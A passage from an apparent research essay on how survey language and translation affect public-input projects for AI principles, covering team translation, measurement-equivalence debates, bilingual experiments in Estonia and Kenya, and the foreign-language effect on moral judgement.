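Back-translation catches some errors, such as "healthy" for "wealthy", but it can miss others. A second translator could easily turn the Danish word for crime back into "crime", and the researchers would see a perfect match. A good translation can also look wrong when translated back. Translators for the European Social Survey had to write the equivalent of "employees and workers" in one language, because the nearest single word for "employees" covered only office staff. A literal-minded checker might have removed "and workers"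 and made the question worse.

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Overview*, the translation chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, therefore recommend team translation and no longer recommend back-translation. Their procedure goes by the name TRAPD, after its five parts:

1. **Translation:** Two or more translators work independently and note any difficulties. Ideally each translates the whole questionnaire. If that costs too much, they divide it up like a pack of cards, so that each gets some questions on every topic.
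2. **Review:** The translators meet with survey experts and go through every question, comparing versions and looking for better ones. Talking through the questions also helps them notice wording that people would write but never say.
3. **Adjudication:** One or more people with the authority to decide settle on the version to test.
4. **Pretesting:** Members of the target population try the questions, and the team revises them if necessary.
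5. **Documentation:** The team records its decisions throughout, so that later researchers know where the versions differ and why.

The main advantage of team translation is that people discuss the translation's meaning directly instead of inferring it from an English copy. Having two drafts also makes it obvious that a question can be translated in more than one way. Mohler and colleagues argue that a team need not cost more overall, because somebody has to review a single translator's work anyway, and translation is a small part of most survey budgets. That argument is weaker for a quick online consultation in seven languages, where recruiting participants is cheap and two translators per language could be a large share of the cost.

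Translating as a team does not guarantee equivalence either. The value questions that Davidov and De Beuckelaer tested came from a survey with rigorous translation procedures, yet in most of the different-language pairs at least one value still failed the equivalence test. Some differences between languages are too large for any translator to remove. In such cases, Mohler and colleagues advise using the closest approximation and recording the difference.

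It also helps to write a source question that is easy to translate. Baumgartner and Weijters pass on some standard advice to use short sentences and specific words, avoid metaphors, and repeat nouns instead of using pronouns. They also describe decentering, in which a team develops the questions in several languages at once and changes the original if it proves hard to translate. Decentering becomes unwieldy with dozens of languages, but a project with English and Swahili could manage it. Before the English version is final, a Swahili speaker might point out that "his relatives" needs to be more precise.

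The European Social Survey, Afrobarometer and the Asian Barometer call for a translated questionnaire for every language group likely to make up at least 5% of a sample. An English-only survey of the Kenyan public would not meet that standard.

### Rewriting the values scale

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a major revision of Schwartz's value questions, with a new set of 20 items for the European Social Survey's twelfth round in 2025–26. The old items usually had two sentences, and a respondent might agree with one but not the other. One item combined the statements that people should do what they're told and that they should follow rules when no one is watching. The new version has a single statement about a person who thinks it important never to violate rules or regulations.

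The survey's team had translators try the items in German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian before settling the English text. The team also gave translators notes on what particular words meant. For example, the note for the item about developing one's own opinions explains that "develop" means building them up independently. A public-input project could do the same. Without a note, a translator given "AI should be respectful" might have to guess whether it refers to polite language or to not contradicting someone's religion.

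The new items refer to "this person" and "they" so that one version suits everyone, but many languages have no neutral equivalent of "they". Where translators had no good alternative, the team let the pronoun match the grammatical gender of the noun. In French, *la personne* is feminine, so the pronoun is *elle* ("she").

Interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian revealed ambiguities that checking word meanings would have missed. Some Ukrainian refugees in Germany said the war had changed them, and asked whether to answer as they were before it or as they were now. One participant did not know which state an item about a strong state referred to. The team added "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" means the country where the respondent lives.

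Sommer and colleagues say that researchers can test the new scale for equivalence once the data are available. But the scale now covers 19 narrower values, and 18 of them have only one item each. Even partial equivalence requires two items per value, so researchers will have to test broader groups of values instead.

### Checking machine translation by machine

AI researchers who survey people in several languages often translate by machine, and some have returned to back-translation as a check. One example is *RealityTest*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers wrote the scenarios in English and had Claude Opus 4.6 translate them, along with the rest of the survey, into Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. The model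 then translated everything back without access to the original, and one of the researchers reviewed the results.

A researcher fluent in French also read early versions of the French translation and found that the conversational tone was getting lost, so the team changed its instructions to the model. Back-translation could easily have missed this problem, because a stiff French sentence can be translated back into relaxed English. No fluent reader checked the Mandarin, Hindi or Spanish survey text in the same way.

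At the end, participants rated how easy the scenarios were to understand and whether any wording seemed awkward. Only 2.2% of clarity ratings were low, with no significant difference between languages. But 18.9% of the Mandarin group and 13.3% of the Hindi group reported a high level of awkward wording, compared with 6.7% to 9.0% of the English, French and Spanish groups. The researchers acknowledge that some Mandarin and Hindi responses may partly reflect the translation.

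Asking participants is an easy and sensible way to check that a translated question is clear, but it can't show that the question is equivalent to the original. The Danes presumably understood their question about crime very well. Only someone who reads both versions can see that two clear questions ask different things.

*RealityTest* collected people's own sentences and did not compare how strongly they held a value, so small shifts in the scenarios matter less there than they would in a vote on principles. A team could save time by using a model's translation as one of the two drafts in TRAPD and having bilingual people review it. The Collective Intelligence Project does something similar by having local people adapt its machine-translated questions, though a single draft gives reviewers fewer alternatives.

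### Is the problem overstated?

Some researchers think their field worries too much about equivalence. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued this in a 2021 article whose title calls non-invariance "an overstated problem with misconceived causes". Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restated the argument in *Against the Mainstream* after two groups of critics had replied.

One of their arguments is that the tests can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. If nearly everyone in one country says that taking bribes is never justified, their answers bunch up at the end of the scale. Answers that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so the loading comes out low even if people understand the question perfectly. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the problem comes from treating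 the answers as points on a continuous scale. Versions of the test that treat them as ordered categories can handle the bunching.

Welzel and colleagues also question whether answers to the items for a value need to be correlated. To measure how much people drink, researchers can add up beer and wine even if beer drinkers rarely touch wine. A values index might work the same way, in which case a test for correlated answers would be the wrong test. They suggest judging an index by whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. For example, countries that score high on support for personal freedom should also have more democratic institutions. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes that the countries' scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, are more conciliatory and treat equivalence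 tests as one important tool among several. But they too warn that an index can predict well and still be biased.

The argument that matters most for public input is about averages. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, summarises it: researchers test equivalence on individuals' answers but compare whole countries, and much of the error in individual answers disappears when they average thousands of them. This is true of random error. In the model, however, averaging removes only ε:

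average x = τ + (λ × average η)

If a translation raises the intercept by 0.4, the average for a million people will still be 0.4 too high. Welzel and colleagues believe that averaging also corrects for non-equivalence, but this is true only if the differences in intercepts are small or happen to cancel out across questions.

Bratt tested how much non-equivalence matters in practice, using questions about trust from 39 countries and almost 547,000 respondents in the European Social Survey. Simple country averages were nearly identical to scores from a statistical method that adjusts for it. Within each survey round, the correlation between the two was at least 0.994 for trust in other people and 0.983 for trust in political institutions. The two also usually matched closely over time within a country, but the correlation for political trust in Belgium was only 0.786.

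These results are reassuring for anyone ranking countries roughly, but less so for a developer using a cut-off to choose principles. European countries differ a great deal in trust, so a small error rarely changes their order. Support for two proposed principles may differ by only a few hundredths of a point, so a small error can decide which one enters the constitution. The adjusted scores are also statistical estimates, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the simple averages are right.

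Bratt also found that an equivalence test can miss a serious problem. During the pandemic, nine countries let people fill in the survey themselves instead of speaking to an interviewer. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and then recovered, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. The obvious explanation is that people express less trust when they aren't trying to impress an interviewer. Yet the test showed fewer signs of non-equivalence in that round than in the rounds before and after it.

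The model explains how this can happen. If a change in the setting lowers the answer to every question in proportion to its loading, the result looks exactly as if people's trust had fallen by some amount d:

x = τ + λ(η − d) + ε

Equivalence tests compare questions with one another, so they are good at finding one bad translation among several good ones. They are much worse at finding an error that shifts the answers to every question in the same way. If Swahili speakers answered every question about family duty a little more respectfully than they would in English, no comparison between those questions could reveal the shift.

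The dispute continues. *The Mismeasure of Culture*, published in June 2025, argues in its subtitle that measurement invariance is "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology. But a public-input project doesn't have to wait for the dispute to be settled. Baumgartner and Weijters recommend asking at least three differently worded questions about each idea, so that an odd result on one stands out. To keep costs down, a developer could do this only for principles close to the cut-off. If a principle passes in Swahili with one wording and fails with the other two, a bilingual reviewer should check the translation before anyone concludes that Swahili speakers want the principle.

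## How the same people answer in different languages

A bilingual person may answer even a well-translated question differently in each of her languages. Comparing Kenyans who chose Swahili with Kenyans who chose English can't reveal this, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), a survey of a dating app's users, has the same limitation. People saw the Russian or English form according to the language of their app, so any gap between the forms could reflect who uses each version.

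### What random assignment isolates

Researchers get around this problem by recruiting people who know both languages and choosing each person's language at random. Every bilingual participant has two possible answers, and the researchers want the average gap between them:

effect = average of (answer in Swahili − answer in English)

Each person answers in only one of the two languages, so nobody can calculate how much the language changed that person's answer. But if researchers assign the languages at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, and the difference between their average answers is a fair estimate of the effect of language.

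When researchers ask the same people the same questions in two languages, participants may remember their first answers and try to be consistent. If the researchers wait a few months to prevent this, opinions may change and some participants will drop out. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, lists six earlier studies that asked people twice. Two found differences between languages, one found them in part of its sample, and three found none. Of five studies that gave each person a single language, four found differences and the fifth found only very minor ones. In one of those four, the groups weren't well matched, because the Hong Kong managers who answered in English were closer to American managers in age, rank and company size than were those who answered in Chinese.

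Random assignment doesn't remove translation faults or the effect of working in a second language. In *Language Barriers*, Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez (2024) randomly assigned English or Spanish forms to 3,026 bilingual Latinos across four studies. They found that some questions about identity, attitudes and political knowledge lacked measurement equivalence.

The estimate also applies only to people who know both languages. Suppose 50% of bilingual Kenyans support a principle when asked in English and 56% when asked in Swahili. The organisers can then expect support among bilingual participants to be about six percentage points higher if they ask in Swahili instead of English. They would still have to ask people who speak only Swahili to find out how many of them support the principle. Those people have no English answer to compare, and they may have had less schooling than bilinguals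 or different experiences.

### Opinions in Estonian and Russian

The best-known experiments of this kind are by the political psychologist Efrén Pérez and the political scientist Margit Tavits. They worked in Estonia, where many people speak both Estonian and Russian. Estonian has one pronoun for "he" and "she" and no grammatical gender, while Russian marks gender on nouns, pronouns and past-tense verbs. Estonian speakers also normally use the present tense to talk about the future. Pérez and Tavits expected that if a language makes speakers mark a distinction, they will have that distinction in mind when they give an opinion.

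Pérez and Tavits first tested the effect of interview language on attitudes toward gender. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (2019), they randomly assigned 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian and Russian to be interviewed in one of the two languages. Those interviewed in Estonian expressed more support for gender equality. Gross (2023), reviewing *Voicing Politics*, Pérez and Tavits's book collecting their experiments, calls the differences small. For example, people interviewed in Russian were slightly more likely to accept that women are more emotional and men more rational.

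A follow-up with 262 people mostly replicated the result and found no language effect on attitudes with no obvious link to gender. It also found some evidence that the effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to social norms about acceptable behaviour. However, an experiment with about 131 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.35 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). If the true effect is small, the follow-up had too few people to confirm it with much confidence. The evidence about norms is weaker still because it compares even smaller groups.

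Pérez and Tavits (2017), in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, applied the same reasoning to the future. If Estonian speakers talk about tomorrow in the present tense, it may seem closer, and they may be more willing to pay now for a later benefit. Among 1,200 bilinguals, those interviewed in Estonian were more supportive of a green tax on petrol. The interview language had no detectable effect on support for criminalising prostitution, which has no obvious connection to the future.

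The researchers also asked people to describe themselves. According to their summary for the American Journal of Political Science, those interviewed in Estonian were more likely to say that they kept working on dull tasks to get ahead and resisted temptation when they had work to do. Pérez and Tavits take these answers as evidence that Estonian makes people think more about the future. But people could equally be describing themselves as more hard-working in Estonian for reasons unrelated to grammar.

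*Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018), also by Pérez and Tavits, examines a language's social standing rather than its grammar. Russian is a minority language in Estonia, so using it might remind people of ethnic divisions. In two experiments with 262 and 1,200 bilinguals, people interviewed in Russian ranked ethnic relations as a more important political issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly.

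These sample sizes match those of the other experiments, so the results may well come from the same two surveys. If so, anything unusual about the participants would have affected all the findings, so together the findings are weaker evidence than several separate studies would be.

Pérez and Tavits also looked for similar patterns in international surveys. People who spoke a language without a distinct future tense at home were 8% more likely to support environmental protection and 17% more likely to have saved money in the previous year. The researchers adjusted for several political and economic differences, but speakers of different languages also tend to grow up with different schools, governments and pension systems. The experiments are better evidence because they compare people in the same country.

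### Knowledge, behaviour and values in Kenya

Some of these questions were about what people wanted, and others were about what they knew. The difference matters for collective alignment because a constitution depends on people's values, not on whether they can name a political party. In an experiment in Kenya, the same participants answered questions about their knowledge, past behaviour and opinions.

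Rhee and Yang surveyed 1,549 Kenyans online in December 2021 and January 2022, randomly assigning each to English or Swahili. They took their questions verbatim from Afrobarometer. They chose these languages because most Kenyans know both to some degree and neither belongs to one ethnic group. English is the language of law, official documents and the leading newspapers, while Kenyans associate Swahili more with markets, workplaces and informal talk.

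| What people answered about | Effect of English, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | +0.31 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Interest in politics | +0.51 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Voting in the last election | +0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Taking part in demonstrations | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| Feeling Kenyan or a member of an ethnic group | +0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Own ethnic group's political influence | +0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |

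The knowledge questions covered facts such as the name of the interior minister and the length of a presidential term. An effect of 0.31 would lift a person from the middle of the Swahili group to about the 62nd percentile. If a public-input project uses a quiz to screen participants, the same person might pass in English and fail in Swahili. This problem may also have affected Rhee and Yang's study, which removed people who failed a simple knowledge check or didn't finish the survey. If more people failed in one language, the remaining groups would no longer be quite alike.

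People who answered in English also reported 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations more formal political activity, such as voting and going to meetings, but fewer protests. Because people were randomly assigned a language, both groups should have voted and protested at similar rates, so the language must have changed what they remembered or were willing to report. At least one group's answers were inaccurate, but the experiment can't show which.

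The results on values and identity are mixed. Language made no detectable difference to whether people identified more as Kenyan or as members of their ethnic group, and the interval rules out an effect much larger than 0.13 in either direction. But people who answered in English were less likely to agree that an elected leader's main responsibility is to help their home community, and less likely to describe their own ethnic group as economically disadvantaged or unfairly treated.

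The question about leaders comes closest to what a constitution might cover, because it is about whether someone with power should favour their own people. A project might similarly ask whether a chatbot should advise a user to put relatives before strangers. If English makes people less willing to endorse loyalty to a community, a principle based on an English survey would be more impartial. Rhee and Yang think people gave the answer that seemed respectable in English, but the experiment doesn't show whether their English or Swahili answers were closer to what they believed.

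### Whether English makes countries look more alike

If English makes people everywhere answer in similar ways, an international survey in English could hide real disagreements. Harzing tested for this effect with 3,419 final-year students, mostly of business, in 24 countries. About half the students in each country received a questionnaire in English, and the rest received it in their native language, one of 18 other languages. In most countries the researchers handed out both versions in the same class, but in some they gave different versions to different classes, a weaker form of random assignment.

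The questionnaire had 68 items on cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing optional courses. For each item, Harzing measured how much countries differed using an F-value:

F = variation between countries ÷ variation within countries

F is close to 1 if countries don't really differ, and it rises as their averages move apart. On 64 of the 68 items, F was higher among students who answered in their native language than among those who answered in English, and on 58 of those items the gap was statistically significant. When students rated whether a person's first responsibility is to family and close friends instead of oneself, F was 11.3 in native languages and 4.2 in English. For whether adults should strive to be independent of their parents, it was 12.0 in native languages and 5.0 in English. Both items are very close to the young man's problem in the question about the sick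 father.

Harzing's explanation is cultural accommodation, in which people unconsciously adapt their answers to the culture they associate with a language. If students in Brazil and Japan answered in English, both groups would shift toward answers that seem natural in English, so their countries would look more alike.

Difficulty with English could produce the same result in at least two other ways. Students who are less sure of their English may misread some items, which adds variation within each country and lowers F. They may also settle for the middle of the scale, which pulls the countries' averages together if students across countries share the habit. Harzing took account of how often students read English, but this is only a rough measure of how well they understood the questionnaire.

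Translation could also create false differences in the native-language answers. If one country's translation makes a statement easier to agree with, the resulting gap will disappear when everyone answers in English. Harzing argues that inaccuracies in particular languages would have little influence on results across 24 countries. That would be true if the errors cancelled out, but differences in either direction raise F, so small errors across 18 translations would tend to make countries look more different than they are.

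Answers to the questions about optional courses suggest that accommodation isn't the whole explanation. Harzing included these questions as a neutral comparison, since there is no obvious English-speaking view on whether to take a course because the lecturer has a good reputation. Yet F was significantly lower in English on seven of the eight items. The effect was only slightly stronger for the questions about values and jobs.

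The study still gives good reason to doubt agreement between countries in an English-only survey. Some of the agreement in OpenAI's survey could come from the use of English, on top of any that came from recruiting only English readers. But Harzing's students answered on rating scales more than 20 years ago, so her figures don't show how much OpenAI's rankings would have changed in other languages.

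### Grammar, memory and the imagined audience

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why bilingual people answer differently in each language. Grammar may draw attention to certain distinctions, people may remember things better in the language they learned them in, or they may infer from the language who is asking and who will read the answer. All three could apply at once, but some results fit one explanation better than the others.

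The main evidence that grammar explains the difference is that Pérez and Tavits found no effect on unrelated topics. If Estonian simply made people more progressive or more agreeable, their answers on those topics should have shifted too. But Estonian and Russian also differ in their status and history in Estonia and in the media that use them. Someone who follows Russian-language television may associate Russian with particular opinions about women, regardless of its grammar.

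Testing more pairs of languages helps with this problem. *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* reports an experiment in which bilinguals from 12 language pairs made economic decisions about the future. They tended to value future events less in the language that marks the present and future more distinctly. This supports the idea about tense more strongly than a single pair can, because the peculiarities of Estonia can't explain it. Languages that share a way of marking time could still have other things in common that explain the result.

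Anderson (2025), in an article also titled *Voicing Politics*, accepts that changing the language changes people's answers but rejects the grammatical explanation. He points out that both Estonian and Russian can express the future through aspect, the part of grammar that shows whether an action is complete. In Estonian, for example, *ma loen raamatut* means "I am reading the book", while *ma loen raamatu läbi* usually means "I will read the book to the end". Both verbs are in the present tense, but the form of the object and the added word *läbi* ("through") make the second sentence about the future. Calling Estonian "futureless" therefore understates how much it distinguishes the present from the future.

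Anderson also objects to the question that asked people to name the "most nationalist" political party. He argues that any Russian translation of "nationalist" also suggests "anti-Russian". He thinks the Russian version therefore hinted at which party to name, so people didn't need a heightened awareness of ethnic divisions to answer. This is a serious problem for that question, and random assignment can't remove this kind of translation fault. But it doesn't explain why people interviewed in Russian also ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue.

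Anderson's own explanation is that every question leaves out some context, which people fill in differently in each language. This is plausible, and the Swahili word *ndugu* for relatives is a good example. But he also concludes that surveys are inherently unreliable because researchers can never control what context people supply. That goes too far, because researchers can write more of the context into the question and see whether the gap between languages shrinks. If "his relatives" becomes "his parents and sisters" and the English and Swahili answers move closer together, the missing context was part of the cause.

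Memory explains the Kenyan results on knowledge better than grammar does, since neither English nor Swahili grammar helps anyone recall the interior minister's name. Kenyans get much of their political news in English. The same may be true of Spanish speakers in the United States, where people learn about civics almost entirely in English, according to Tavits in an article by WashU, her university. Gross describes two experiments in which bilingual Americans found it somewhat easier to recall political information in English.

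In Kenya, answering in English raised scores on political knowledge and reports of participation only among people who spoke it well. Rhee and Yang argue that memory explains this better than a wish to impress, because even people with poor English know that it is the language of authority and could try to look like good citizens. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people with poor English may have misunderstood some questions, which could have hidden any attempt to give respectable answers.

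The imagined audience matters more for questions about values, which have no correct answer to remember. The Kenyan survey had no interviewer, so the language was one of the few clues to who might be asking. English could suggest a government office or a foreign organisation, and people may be reluctant to tell either one that a leader should favour the home community. University of Colorado Boulder (2024) describes research in India by Jaroslav Tir and Shane Singh, who argue that using a native language signals that a message is meant for one group and not for outsiders. They tested this by randomly assigning bilingual Indians to a Hindi or English survey about their views of Muslims and Chinese people.

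The results on ethnicity also suggest that people's answers depend on which group they associate with a language. In Estonia, Russian is a minority's language, and using it made ethnic relations seem more important. Tavits says this happened even when the speakers belonged to the ethnic majority, so their own background can't fully account for it. In Kenya, Swahili and English don't belong to particular ethnic groups, and switching between them had no detectable effect on ethnic identity. The countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people respond to a language's social associations.

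Researchers can't always predict the answers from those associations. *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered* tested whether Spanish would increase support for COVID-19 health rules among bilingual Latinos in the United States. The researchers expected it to, by reminding people of norms about helping others, and they recorded this prediction before collecting data from 1,645 adults. The people assigned to Spanish instead supported the rules less than those assigned to English. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that Swahili will bring out more communal values and correct for it in advance.

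The explanations also call for different remedies. If people answer differently because of what they remember, organisers can give everyone the same background information before asking for an opinion. If people answer differently because they imagine a different audience, organisers can tell them who is asking and how the answers will be used. Reminding people of social norms might also shrink the gap, but in a project meant to find out what the public values, it would risk telling participants what to say.

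### Testing the effect on questions about AI

None of these experiments asked people how an AI model should behave. Their results make it plausible that language also affects answers to such questions, especially those that touch on family, gender or group loyalty, but they can't show how large the effect would be. People may have weaker opinions about chatbots than about taxes or elections, which would leave more room for language to influence them. But some questions about AI may bring similar ideas to mind in any language, which would make the effect smaller.

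A developer could find out fairly cheaply. It could recruit Kenyans who read both languages, randomly assign them to English or Swahili, and ask them to rank the same four replies to the young man. The main requirement is enough participants. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.31, like the one on political knowledge in Kenya, would take about 170 people per language. An effect of 0.15 would take about 710. That may sound too small to worry about, but on a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, it amounts to seven or eight percentage points, which could easily decide whether a principle passes. OpenAI's survey had only about 1,000 participants across 19 countries, so even if it had used several languages, it couldn't have measured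 effects of this size within most of them.

The developer could also give a third group a reworded English version. If answers to the two English versions differed as much as answers in English and Swahili did, the developer would have less reason to attribute the gap between languages to language itself. It should also record each participant's first language and how well they know the other, which would help separate the interview-language effect from the foreign-language effect.

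## Moral judgement in a second language

Most research on moral judgement in a foreign language uses two thought experiments about a runaway train. In the footbridge dilemma, the train is about to kill five people, and you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a heavy man. You can stop the train only by pushing him in front of it, which will kill him. In the switch dilemma, you can save the five people by pulling a switch that sends the train down another track, where it will kill one person.

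Psychologists call it utilitarian to sacrifice one person to save five, because the reason for doing so is the outcome. They call a refusal deontological if it follows a moral rule, such as a rule against killing, whatever the outcome. The footbridge dilemma is personal, meaning you would use force on the victim yourself, and the switch dilemma is impersonal.

### Pushing the man in Spanish and English

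In the first experiment of *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. They randomly assigned each person to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later, at 14 on average. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign language. The gap was 7.5 percentage points in Korea, where nobody who read the dilemma in Korean chose to push. It was 65 points in Israel, but that group had 18 people.

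The two groups were slightly less comparable than random assignment would suggest, because the researchers checked comprehension only in the foreign-language group. They dropped 41 people from that group who had not understood the scenario.

Their second experiment had 725 students, some of them native English speakers who had learned Spanish and the others native Spanish speakers who had learned English. Overall, 18% would push the man when they answered in their native language and 44% when they answered in the foreign one. The design also separates the foreign-language effect from the interview-language effect, because each language was native to one group and foreign to the other:

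| Would push the man | Answered in English | Answered in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Both groups were more willing to push when using a foreign language, so Spanish itself does not explain the increase. Using Spanish raised the share willing to push by 22 points among native English speakers and lowered it by 28 points among native Spanish speakers. On average, the effect of Spanish was −3 points and the effect of using a foreign language was 25 points.

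More random guessing in a foreign language is unlikely to explain the rise from 18% to 44%. Guessing pushes percentages toward 50, but about four in five students would have had to answer at random to produce that rise. That much guessing would also have cut the share who pulled the switch from 81% to about 56%, but the actual share was 80%.

The sample of 725 makes the result look more certain than it is, because everyone in a classroom answered in the same language. A class of criminology students may differ from a class of architecture students in ways other than language, and the statistical tests treated classmates' answers as independent.

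### How large the effect is and who shows it

Later estimates are smaller. A 2021 meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues found that using a foreign language increased utilitarian choices by 0.22 standard deviations, according to *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Białek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025). In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.23. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.12 for everyday moral judgements, and they concluded that there was no effect on the last two.

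*Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found the effect in footbridge dilemmas, and found that more proficient people were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. The pooled odds ratio for the effect was 1.64, so if 20% of people would push the man in their native language, about 29% would in a foreign one. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the pooled effect on personal dilemmas very small, but a difference of nine percentage points could decide a close vote on a principle.

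Proficiency seems to matter a good deal. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments and converted each sample's average proficiency rating to a scale from 0 to 100. In samples rated below 70, nearly 85% of the experiments on personal dilemmas found an effect, compared with about half in samples rated 70 or above. Experiments on impersonal dilemmas rarely found one at either level.

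Counting significant results is a crude method, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The 57 experiments also came from only 11 articles, most of which relied on people's own ratings of their proficiency. But other findings fit the pattern. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe experiments in which Swedes were more willing to push the man in French than in Swedish, but no more willing in English, which they knew much better than French. The effect also did not appear when Swedes answered in Norwegian, which is very similar to Swedish.

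People who grew up with both languages may not show the effect. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés et al., 2023) found no difference between Catalan and Spanish in 52 students who had learned both early and spoke both very well. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (Wong and Ng, 2018) found that, among 86 people who had learned English and Chinese early, the effect depended on which language was dominant. A project that records only whether English is a participant's first language would miss when they learned each language and which one is dominant.

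### The same decisions with less confidence

The strongest challenge to the effect comes from two preregistered studies. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, recruited native English-speaking Americans fluent in Spanish. In the first study, 150 people read 24 dilemmas in either English or Spanish. For each one, they gave a quick answer, rated how sure they felt, and then decided again with no time limit.

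Language made almost no difference to what participants decided, but it did affect how they reached their decisions. Those who answered in Spanish took about 17 seconds to reconsider, compared with nine in English, and their odds of changing their minds were more than twice as high. They also ended up less confident, at 5.28 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.66 in English.

The second study, with 121 people and a different set of dilemmas, again found no effect of language on moral choices. This time confidence was only slightly lower in Spanish, and the difference could be due to chance. Among people answering in Spanish, those whose Spanish was weaker relative to their English were less confident.

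Hu and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured positive results, which would make the pooled estimates too high. That may be right, but the participants in their own studies were also unlikely to show the effect. These participants rated their Spanish about 5.5 out of seven, or roughly 75 on the 100-point scale, and only half of earlier experiments at that level found an effect. They also had to pass a comprehension quiz in their assigned language before starting, which probably removed weaker Spanish speakers from the Spanish group. The studies are good evidence that fluent people decide much the same way in both languages, but weaker evidence about people who read English with effort.

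The loss of confidence matters even when decisions stay the same. A ranking of chatbot replies records which reply a participant put first but not how close she came to choosing another.

### Judging someone else's decision

Judging a chatbot's reply is more like judging other people's conduct, which people do all the time, than like choosing between lives, which they rarely have to do. Białek and colleagues interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga, a Tanzanian language, about a man whose action saves five people from a wildebeest stampede but kills another. In one version he guides the herd toward a single villager, and in another he asks an unsuspecting person to make a noise that attracts the herd.

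Participants who heard the stories in Swahili, their second language, rated the man about 1.2 points more moral on a ten-point scale than those who heard them in Chagga. The Swahili group also rated him about a point braver. The researchers found no sign that the language difference depended on how directly he caused the death.

One interpreter translated the stories into both languages and nobody independently checked the translations, so the Swahili versions may have made the man sound better. The researchers also asked only about a man who sacrificed someone, so they can't tell whether Swahili made people more utilitarian or just more forgiving. A man who refused to act might also have received higher ratings in Swahili.

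The study is relevant to public-input projects in East Africa, where translating a survey from English into Swahili lets many more people take part, but many of them will still be answering in a second language. The Tanzanian participants had learned Swahili informally, so the effect may not depend on classroom learning.

### Why a foreign language might change the answer

Researchers have offered several explanations, and they disagree about whether a person's answer in their native language or in a foreign one is a better guide to what they value. Most recently, Dias Costa (2026) argues in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* that a foreign language makes moral reasons harder to form and express.

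| Explanation | What it predicts | Better guide to the person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Less emotion | Upsetting dilemmas show the largest effect, and weaker feelings account for it | The foreign-language answer if feelings distort judgement, or the native one if they express values |
| More deliberation | People reason better and give more weight to consequences | The foreign-language answer |
| Weaker access to norms | People become more lenient about broken rules, even when breaking them does no wider good | The native-language answer |
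| Effort and limited expression | People give fewer rule-based reasons, especially if they are less fluent | The native-language answer |

Costa and colleagues favoured the first explanation, and the difference between the footbridge and switch results supports it. Kyriakou and Mavrou (2025) add some direct evidence in *I can't kill them, but I can throw them over the bridge*, which asked about the same dilemmas using either emotive or neutral wording. The emotive questions led to more rule-based answers, but only in people's first language. A foreign language increased utilitarian choices in the sacrificial dilemmas even when the question was neutral, so emotive wording in the question can't be the whole cause.

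Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested the emotional explanation more directly. Using a foreign language reduced people's distress in both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but this reduction did not account for the change in their choices. They proposed instead that a foreign language makes moral and social norms come to mind less readily. In another of their experiments, described by Kyriakou and Mavrou, people were more willing to keep money from a lost wallet when they read about it in a foreign language. Keeping the money serves no greater good, so the result fits weaker norms better than greater concern for consequences. However, Zhu and colleagues' pooled results suggest that everyday cases don't show the effect consistently, which would weaken the norms explanation.

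The evidence that people deliberate more in a foreign language is weak. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one of three logic puzzles, compared with 47% of those using their native one. But Hu and colleagues cite two other studies that found no difference on such puzzles. Their own participants spent longer on the dilemmas in a foreign language without deciding differently, and probably spent some of that extra time reading. *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 570 people in total. Participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones in a foreign language, whereas better reasoning should have made them more accurate.

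#### Dias Costa's argument

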